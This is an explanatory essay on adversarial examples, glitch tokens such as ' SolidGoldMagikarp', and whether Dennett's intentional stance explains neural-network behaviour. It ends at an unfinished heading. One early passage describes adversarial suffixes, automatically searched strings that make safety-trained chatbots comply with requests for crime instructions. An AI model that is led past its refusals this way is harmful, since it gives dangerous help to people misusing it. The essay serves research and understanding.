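# Adversarial inputs, glitch tokens and the limits of explaining AI behaviour by beliefs and goals

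## Three kinds of strange behaviour and three ways to explain a system

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Some networks, called classifiers, sort images into categories. Others, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. People commonly explain both the way they explain each other, in terms of beliefs and goals. They say that a classifier "thinks" a picture shows a cat, or that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru and "wants" to be helpful. These explanations often predict fairly well what the system will do next, but they fail badly on certain inputs. Some of these inputs are adversarial examples, which somebody has deliberately altered to change a model's answer. Others are glitch tokens, items in a language model's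 vocabulary that make the model behave strangely. Both bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a description in terms of beliefs and goals to be true of a system.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and then shifted each of the numbers that encode it by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image format records. The two pictures look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images, reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers are still studying the effect, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from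 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also introduces it with a panda.

In the next case, developers have trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. It declines when someone asks for instructions for a crime, but complies when the person sends the same request with an adversarial suffix, a string of word fragments and punctuation found by an automatic search. Researchers demonstrated this on several chat models in 2023. A human reader would take the suffix for a typing accident. It contains no argument and no false claim about who is asking.

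The last case, glitch tokens, arose by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were studying the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models when they kept finding odd entries, including the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute", reliably over many attempts. Asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports similar behaviour in two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which treated the string " Nameeee" variously as an emoji and as a mathematical expression.

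### How a classifier gets from numbers to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the first report of adversarial examples in deep networks, treats a classifier as a function from a list of pixel values to one of k labels.

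The function works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies another simple operation to the sums. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Szegedy and colleagues tested the idea that each activation stands for something, such as a stripe or an ear. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then the images that scored highest on a random mixture of units. The images in each collection shared visible features, and neither collection was more orderly than the other. The researchers concluded that any meaning the activations carry belongs to the whole space of activations, so a direction in that space (a particular mixture of many activations) can be as informative as a single unit.

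The last layer produces one score per label. A step called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100% by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Two labels with scores of 2 and 1, for example, receive 73% and 27%. If the second score rises to 4 while the first stays at 2, the second label's share rises to 88%. In reports about classifiers, "confidence" means this share. It measures how far one score stands above the others and does not necessarily reflect how good the evidence in the picture is.

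### What a gradient tells a searcher

During training, the program computes a loss for each example, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a small share. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process a very large number of times.

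The same calculation can run with the weights fixed and the input free to vary. The gradient then has one entry per pixel value, which shows whether slightly increasing that value would push the network towards the correct label or away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues made the gibbon picture by keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that pushes the network away from the correct label. The change added to the panda, called a perturbation, looks like coloured static.

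Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations computed for a particular classifier reduced its accuracy to zero, although their standard deviation was only about 0.06, compared with 1 for the noise. The harm depends on the direction of the change, and random changes are almost never in a harmful direction. Researchers have disagreed about why such directions exist.

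### Tokens, embeddings and safety training

A language model also works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer has to convert text into them. It cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its position in a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that Rumbelow and Watkins examined have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Oddly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token, number 43,453.

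The model has an embedding for every token, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Training sets these numbers along with the other weights. Tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings, and Rumbelow and Watkins found many clusters of related tokens when they sorted the vocabulary by distance. The next steps resemble the classifier's. Layers turn the embeddings into activations, the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

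The model therefore never receives letters. A person can copy out a meaningless word one character at a time. To repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a language model has to turn the embedding of token 43,453 into a high score for token 43,453. If it has not learned to do this in training, it has no spelling to copy from instead.

Tokens also can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, which matters when searching for adversarial inputs. A pixel value can rise by 0.007, but there is no token slightly above "panda". Token embeddings are continuous, however, so gradients still carry some information about which parts of a text affect the output.

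After its first training, on a huge body of text, a model continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on judgements of which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and declines requests for dangerous help. This second stage, which includes what developers call safety training, changes the model's existing weights. Companies may also put separate filters around a model, but the refusal itself is still a continuation of the text, which further training has made very probable after a certain kind of request. The natural explanation is that the model believes the request is harmful and wants to avoid harm. Dennett's work provides a way to judge how useful that explanation is.

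### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that explaining something by its beliefs and goals is one of three strategies anyone can use to predict it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the strategies with the example of a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

The player could take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. That would mean tracing the effects of the input energies through the machine until it printed the move. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", though he grants that it would work in principle.

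From the design stance, the player would predict the machine's move from what it was built to do, assuming that it works as designed. Someone with a copy of the program could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. The level of detail in design-stance predictions depends on whether the working parts are taken to be the routines that generate strategies, the multipliers and dividers beneath them, or the transistors and switches beneath those.

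By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and goals and asking which move would be most rational given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the position on the board. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes working out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. He writes, for example, that the computer will leave your knight alone because it knows of a line of play that would lose it a rook, and it does not want that. Such reasoning seldom singles out one move, but it can narrow the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

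Each step up from the physical stance makes prediction more convenient but requires another assumption. To use the design stance, one must assume that nothing has broken. To use the intentional stance, one must also assume that the design is good enough to produce the rational move. When an assumption fails, one has to return to a stance that doesn't require it. Dennett holds that one can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, as in "it won't work with all that flood water in it". His later example is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, where knowing the clock's design doesn't help one predict what it will do.

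The intentional stance can also fail when a machine is in perfect repair, because the machine is less rational than the player assumed. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first adjust the beliefs or goals we ascribed to him (he must not have heard, or he must not know English) and only later question his rationality. As exceptions accumulate, the ascriptions become more cumbersome, until we stop assuming rationality and predict from the design stance. For example, if a chess program gave away its queen in one particular type of position, an opponent who had noticed the flaw would do better to remember it than to look for a goal that would explain it.

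Neural networks fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Working through GoogLeNet's multiplications by hand would be a low-level design-stance prediction, since it follows the program, and it would correctly predict "gibbon" for the altered picture. A higher-level design-stance prediction, that the network will name the animal because it was trained to name animals, gives "panda" and fails. The intentional prediction, that the network can tell what is in the picture and will report it, also fails. Yet the hardware and the arithmetic work as well when the network answers "gibbon" as when it answers "panda", so it is doubtful whether Dennett's rule for malfunctions applies here.

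### Failure at the edges or failure throughout

If a description in terms of beliefs and goals fails on these inputs, does it fail only there, or does the failure show that it was never right?

In 1971 Dennett set aside whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because it was enough that ascribing them worked. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, with nothing further to find out. On this view, predictive failures count directly against ascribing beliefs to a system. The successes also have to be of the right kind. Dennett imagines ascribing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everybody already knew it would, and someone chose the belief and desire afterwards to fit.

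There is a good case that the damage is local. Dennett never claimed that the strategy works perfectly. He sees beliefs and goals as a real pattern in behaviour, a regularity that can be described more briefly than by listing every instance, and such a pattern can have exceptions. Nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier, but it was still an amplifier before it melted. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for AI researchers, makes a similar point about inputs unlike those a system normally meets. Intentional predictions will fail on some of them, just as knowing a computer's design does not help once the computer is under liquid helium.

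Goodfellow and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about classifiers. They wrote that networks with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that determine the right label. The networks have built "a Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring pictures but turns out to be a fake elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a principle that would support them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants is justified only when it unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, and does nothing else. The chemical then explains all of its behaviour, and "it wants food" adds nothing. Bennett also quotes Dennett's view that a much simpler mechanical explanation, once confirmed, disconfirms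 the intentional one. It is unclear whether anybody has such an explanation for a large network, because the arithmetic is mechanical but, with 150,528 inputs, hardly simple.

The amplifier comparison also makes the failures sound further from ordinary inputs than they are. Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. This rules out the idea that the failures lie far from ordinary inputs, where no one would expect good behaviour. It does not establish the Potemkin village view, because such examples almost never occur among ordinary photographs.

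The gibbon label is hard to explain as a false belief. A defender of belief talk could say that GoogLeNet now believes the picture shows a gibbon and is reporting that belief, as people often say of one another. But Dennett holds that a false belief needs a history made up mostly of true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. It is unclear what the corresponding history would be for the panda. The only change was to a long list of numbers, each altered by 0.007, and nobody looking at the picture could have said beforehand that "gibbon" was the belief to ascribe. Ascribing the belief only after the label appears is about as useful for prediction as saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is.

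## What it takes for behaviour to make no sense as belief and goal

The gibbon label suggests a definition. A response to an input is unintelligible at the intentional level (the level of beliefs and goals) if no beliefs and goals we could attribute to the system, consistent with its other behaviour, would have led us to expect that response.

"No ascription" covers every set of beliefs and goals that anybody could propose, so someone can always overturn a verdict of unintelligibility by proposing one that works. The ascription must fit the system's other behaviour, which rules out a belief invented to explain a single response. It must also lead one to expect the response, but other responses can be equally expected. Dennett's chess player could narrow the computer's options to perhaps half a dozen moves, and any of those would be intelligible. The definition applies to one response to one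 input, so a person or a network can be unintelligible for a moment and make sense the rest of the time.

### What the definition leaves out

A false belief can make good sense of behaviour. Bennett imagines an animal that catches flies and sometimes snaps up a piece of bark, about the size and shape of a fly, that the wind has blown past it. The animal's situation closely resembles others in which the same movement would have brought it food, and anyone who thought it was after flies would have expected the snap.

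Irrational behaviour is often as easy to understand as rational behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) describes a man called Smith who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives. Smith stares at a chocolate bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. His desire is irrational, but most people could have predicted it.

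Being able to predict behaviour is different from being able to make sense of it through beliefs and goals. Nobody can predict the numbers a man will pick for the lottery with his eyes shut, but it is obvious what he is trying to do. Anyone who has run the altered panda image through GoogLeNet once can predict the label on the next run, because the same weights and input give the same scores. They can do this from memory, without finding any beliefs or goals that make sense of the label.

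Understanding the mechanism also matters little to whether behaviour makes sense as belief and goal. Stich recounts an example of Dennett's in which two robots, Ruth and Sally, act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a quite different method. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well. Conversely, we can inspect every multiplication GoogLeNet performs, and "gibbon" still makes no sense as a report of what is in the picture.

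Unintelligible behaviour is hardest to distinguish from behaviour based on concepts that differ from ours. A toddler who calls a sheep and then a cow "dog" seems to be guessing, until her father notices that she uses the word for every four-legged animal and can predict what she will call a goat. Her behaviour was intelligible all along, because the definition doesn't require the ascribed beliefs to use our concepts. A classifier might also sort pictures by categories that people can't see, so its answers aren't necessarily unintelligible just because they baffle us. But anyone who proposes such a category has to use it to predict the next case, as the father did.

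### Stich and Dennett on irrationality

Smith and his chocolate are awkward for Dennett because the intentional stance assumes rationality. As Stich reconstructs the view, an intentional system believes, wants and does what it ought to. It ought not to hold contradictory beliefs, and it ought to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. People fall short of both standards. If we used "belief" only in this idealised sense, we could no longer say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. We give explanations like these all the time, and we rely on them to blame and excuse people. Psychologists who study errors of reasoning would also have nothing to study. In a later paper, Stich (1985) sides with those psychologists against philosophers who argue that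 no experiment could show that people are irrational.

Stich finds two answers in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. According to the hard line, talk of beliefs no longer applies when a person is irrational, and we have to go back to the design stance or the physical stance. Dennett wrote of a man who avows contradictory beliefs that there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich replies with the example of a boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

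Dennett claimed that when a prediction fails, we adjust the beliefs and goals before we question anyone's rationality. Stich accepts this only for mistakes that we can't imagine making ourselves, and he contrasts two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months after the accident. Nobody finds it strange that Oscar missed the implication. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. Suppose he says that he had memorised the rule, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to give the order. We would suspect a hidden motive, because we find it so hard to imagine failing in that way.

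The soft line allows for imperfect systems with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett had doubts about it, and compared fixing a permissible level of error to adding a rule to chess under which a game with no more than k illegal moves counts as legal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because knowing a system's particular weakness helps predict which errors it will make, not just how many are allowed. If a boy regularly forgets to carry the one, his customers can work out in advance which sums he will get wrong.

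*True Believers* has little on the problem beyond the advice to start from perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. Dennett discussed it at length in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). His considered position is that people come close enough to rationality for the stance to work, and that this rationality is less demanding than perfect logic. Stich quotes him granting that we learn from experience how people go wrong and correct our predictions, while insisting that this knowledge rests on a framework of rational norms.

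Stich would drop the norms altogether. In his view, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" sincerely. The similarity depends partly on what else she would conclude. We therefore compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal, which is why we can still say what a person believes when her mistakes are familiar, but not when they are very strange.

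If a system behaves sensibly except on rare inputs, Dennett could keep the intentional stance for ordinary inputs and predict its behaviour on the others from the design stance, without having to say what it believed during a lapse. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his view that in such degenerate cases there is "no fact of the matter" about exactly which beliefs a person has, although it is an objective fact when and why this happens. Stich would first want to know what kind of mistake the system makes. A chatbot that makes an error in a long multiplication resembles the boy with the lemonade, but one that answers "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" is further from us than Otto. Stich also takes beliefs to be internal states that cause behaviour, so for him a bizarre lapse could be evidence that the states behind the sensible answers are not beliefs either.

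Stich seems right that ordinary irrationality makes sense in terms of beliefs and goals, and it is intelligible under the definition above. But his own standard is resemblance to us, so a machine sufficiently different from us would be unintelligible even if we could predict everything it did by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. The definition therefore uses prediction as the criterion, as Dennett does.

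### Two tests

Nobody can check every possible ascription of beliefs and goals, so we need a quicker sign of whether a response depends on what the input means. Bennett's principle that beliefs and wants must unite episodes that otherwise differ suggests one. He considers a monkey that gives a warning cry, which may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near or merely to climb a tree. To support the richer explanation, Bennett wants cases in which the cry would get the others to act on the news of a leopard in some way other than climbing a tree. The more varied the cases that have only the leopard in common, the stronger the grounds for mentioning leopards in the explanation.

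The same reasoning works for sentences and pictures. A rewording test changes the form of the input as much as possible while keeping its meaning. If the response persists across many rewordings, it probably depends on meaning, because the inputs have little else in common. A surface test changes something small that doesn't affect the meaning, such as the typeface or the spacing. If the response then disappears, it depends at least partly on something other than meaning.

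Neither test is conclusive. A sentry who opens the gate to anyone who says "swordfish" will not open it for "large fish with a pointed snout", and someone who laughs at a pun will not laugh at a paraphrase of it. Both fail the rewording test, but their behaviour makes sense because the exact words matter to them. Before calling a response unintelligible, one should check whether the system could have a belief about the wording itself.

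### Five hard cases

Suppose a woman talks her brother into lending her his car. He would probably still have agreed if she had made the same case in other words or by letter, but he might have refused if he had learned that she had lost her licence. His response depends on what she told him, and it makes sense even if her argument was bad. Adversarial suffixes would resemble this case only if the gibberish meant something to the model, which experiments would need to test.

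A seizure set off by a flashing warning light is at the other extreme. A steady red lamp or a written sign would also mean "danger" but wouldn't set off the seizure. Slowing the flashes might prevent the seizure without changing the message. The patient's beliefs about the danger play no part in the seizure, which a doctor who knows the patient may predict very well from facts about the patient's brain.

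Slips of the tongue are harder to test because they seldom recur. A passenger giving directions points right but says "left". If the driver repeats the question, she says "right". Everything else she does, including the pointing and the correction, fits the belief that the turning is on the right, but that belief does not explain why she said "left". Strictly speaking, that one word makes no sense in terms of her beliefs and goals. Such slips are ordinary, though, and nobody takes one as a reason to doubt that she has beliefs about the road.

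A cook misreads "tsp" as "tbsp" and adds a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon. Her mistake fails both tests, since "one teaspoonful" or a clearer typeface would have prevented it. No belief or goal explains why she misread the letters, but what she does next makes sense given her belief that the recipe calls for a tablespoon. That belief predicts which spoon she will take from the drawer, what she will answer if someone asks her how much salt to use, and her surprise when she tastes the soup.

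The panda picture fails the tests too, at least if people are the judges of what it means, which counts against defending the gibbon belief as a misreading like the cook's. Undoing changes of 0.007 that nobody can see brings back the label "panda", and there is no reason to expect "gibbon" for a second, unaltered photograph of the same animal. GoogLeNet also has nothing like the cook's spoon, answer and surprise. It only produces a share for each label, so the supposed belief has no further consequences that anyone could check. If the network could answer questions, one could ask how long the animal's arms are, and a reply that fitted a gibbon would support the comparison with the cook.

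### Beliefs invented afterwards

We can always find a belief and a goal that fit a response after the event. We can say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did whenever it received that input, and believed that it had received it. Less obvious explanations are also available, because an odd belief can always make up for an odd goal. A man who puts up his umbrella in the rain presumably wants to stay dry, but he might want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Likewise, GoogLeNet might believe that faint static indicates a gibbon, or it might have recognised the panda and wanted to mislead us.

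These stories explain little because they could be given for any answer. If the network had answered "toaster", the same two stories would have worked with one word changed. They also don't describe a real pattern. Each adversarial example would need its own belief, and stating a belief that covers a single picture takes at least as many words as listing that picture as an exception.

A belief attributed to someone after the fact can still turn out to be correct, provided that it has consequences beyond the case that prompted it. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" Dennett thinks it would take "a bit of a story" before we accepted that the man really believed rabbits were birds, and a good story would also account for other things he said and did. The belief attributed to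 the boy at the lemonade stand is easy to check. If he believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents, he will swap one for 23 pennies, and every customer who pays with a quarter will be two cents short. If he is bad at sums, his errors will vary in size, some will favour the customer, and he will make fewer of them when the sums are easy. The static theory of gibbons could gain support in the same way, by predicting the network's answers to altered pictures that nobody has yet shown it.

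## Why tiny image changes alter a classifier's answer

The explanation that the classifier believes static indicates gibbons would be more credible if the static in the panda picture had something to do with gibbons, but researchers disagree about whether it does. One explanation is that the static is a very large number of tiny changes whose effects add up. Another is that it imitates faint patterns that occur in photographs of gibbons but that people can't see. A more recent explanation is that the error results from the way networks store more concepts than they have room for.

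### The discovery

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a classifier mislabel it, even when the classifier had labelled the original correctly. It had seemed reasonable to assume that a classifier that does well on new photographs would also cope with such changes. For a given picture and a given wrong label, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value within its normal range. Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard in general, so they used an approximation. The changes they found made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label one picture after another "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

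Perturbations made to fool one network can also fool a different one, an effect called transfer. To test for this, the researchers split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a separate network on each. They altered test pictures to fool one network, then gave the same pictures to the other. It misread 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% when the pictures carried random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misread 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise. Because the two networks had no training pictures in common, these results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a single training run.

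Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely improbable "pockets", scattered so densely that there is one near almost every picture, much as there are fractions arbitrarily close to any number. They also calculated a limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. These limits allow a tiny change to grow greatly, but they don't show that any change grows that much, or explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

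### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the pockets were unnecessary. Their explanation starts from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights for one label, say "gibbon". If someone changes the pixel values by small amounts η₁ to ηₙ, the score changes by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Suppose that no pixel value may move by more than ε. The score then rises most if every pixel value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel value with a negative weight goes down by ε. All the terms in the sum are now positive, and if m is the average size of a weight, the total increase is

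ε × m × n

The limit ε does not depend on the size of the picture, but n grows with the number of pixels. A change too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore have a large effect on the score if the picture has enough pixels.

Suppose a picture has 150,528 pixel values, every weight is 0.001 in size and every value changes by 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.00001, but if they all move it upward, the score rises by about 1.5. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so the score moves by only about 0.004. Two labels with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 73% and 27%. Adding 1.5 to the lower score raises that label's share to 62% and makes it the winner. Adding 0.004 raises its share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

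GoogLeNet does more than compute a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They say designers choose nearly linear parts because these make training easier. In many networks, the only operation between layers besides weighted sums replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Their experiments with handwritten digits support this. They changed each pixel value by 0.25, which is much more than in the panda example, but people can still read the digits. A classifier with no intermediate layers then got 99.9% of the pictures wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As the researchers changed a digit further in the harmful direction, the scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines. The wrong label also persisted over a wide range, which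 one would not expect if the errors lay in thin pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a simple classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s. Small changes to the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The most damaging perturbation for such a classifier follows directly from the signs of its weights, so the failure isn't mysterious. Yet to a person, the perturbation looks unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

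The linear account explains transfer by supposing that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one will usually cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving one network's adversarial examples to a simple linear classifier. When both models got a picture wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear type of network, whose scores fall off with distance from stored templates, agreed with the first network in only 54.3% of their shared mistakes. Its average confidence in its mistakes was just 1.2%.

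A network may not need to have learned anything to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces them in fully connected networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't been trained on any images, so in its case the static can't represent a pattern in photographs.

There is also evidence against the linear account. A network whose only non-linear operation is replacing negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within regions of the space of possible pictures, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pictures and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies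 the basic assumption of the linear account. That seems to me too strong a verdict on the whole idea, since the network's output can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many borders if the slope changes little at each one.

The derivation also doesn't show that an increase of 1.5 is enough to change the classifier's answer. The score of an ordinary picture is itself a sum of 150,528 terms, so the increase matters only if the scores of competing labels are about that close together. Goodfellow and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit weights spread thinly over many pixels, but they don't explain why training should produce such weights.

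### Patterns that people cannot see

One possible reason is that such weights make the classifier more accurate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, with no special status for features like ears and tails. If photographs of gibbons tend to share some faint texture, a network that responds to it will do better, whether or not a person could see the texture.

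"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a picture, such as a measure of how furry it is. Suppose that there are only two labels, +1 and −1, and that the feature's average over all pictures is zero. The feature is useful if multiplying it by the correct label and averaging over all pictures gives a positive number. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, a texture that shifts pixel values by 0.003 could reliably indicate a gibbon, but an adversary allowed to shift them by 0.007 could erase it from a picture of a gibbon or add it to a picture of a panda.

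To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They gave each picture a new label and added a small perturbation that made an existing classifier answer with that label. A picture labelled "dog", for example, might still obviously show a deer to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels.

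In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random. In another, they followed a fixed rule under which every deer was labelled "dog". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
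| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking, despite its lower accuracy, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would have labelled ordinary deer as dogs and scored close to zero. To label them as deer, the trained network had to rely on something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

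The new network used what it learned from the perturbations to label unaltered pictures. This comes close to providing the missing support for the idea that the classifier treats static as a sign of a gibbon. If the static added to the panda picture is of this kind, it does resemble something about gibbons, and it is debatable whether the network was wrong or used a different standard from ours. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are not foreign to us.

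The account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The types that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Goh (2019) questioned what the experiment proves, showing in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because faint traces of the right shape would have to outweigh plainly visible shapes that all point to the wrong label.

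In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on pictures that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and it also did well on the original test. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. This makes it harder to say what the new network gets from the perturbed pictures, because wrong labels can carry information when they are not wrong at random. For example, a child who knew only that a friend confuses deer with dogs, and never with lorries, could infer that deer look more like dogs than lorries.

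The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He looked for perturbations that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task from different random starting weights. These perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from a standard search fooled the chosen network about as often and fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

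Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own perturbations. The new network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7% when he used standard perturbations. It had learned the visible shapes instead of the perturbations, and gave the label the rule required (calling a deer a "dog", for instance) 75.9% of the time. His perturbations evidently contained little or nothing that helps classify ordinary pictures.

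Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures are either all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a large network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust early in training and became fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

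Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their original paper says this in a footnote. They added that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. Both sides seem to be right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use the data's features from those that do not, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights.

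So the gibbon label could have either origin, and the panda picture alone doesn't show which. Testing the same picture on other networks would help. If they also labelled it "gibbon", the static would probably contain something that correlates with gibbons in photographs. If only GoogLeNet did, there would be no reason to believe that static indicates gibbons.

It is also unclear how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from these features alone, and questions whether they are useful in the way that ordinary features are. The account by Ilyas and colleagues also does little to explain how a network represents a faint pattern internally, or why its internal arrangement should make the pattern so easy to exploit.

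### More concepts than dimensions

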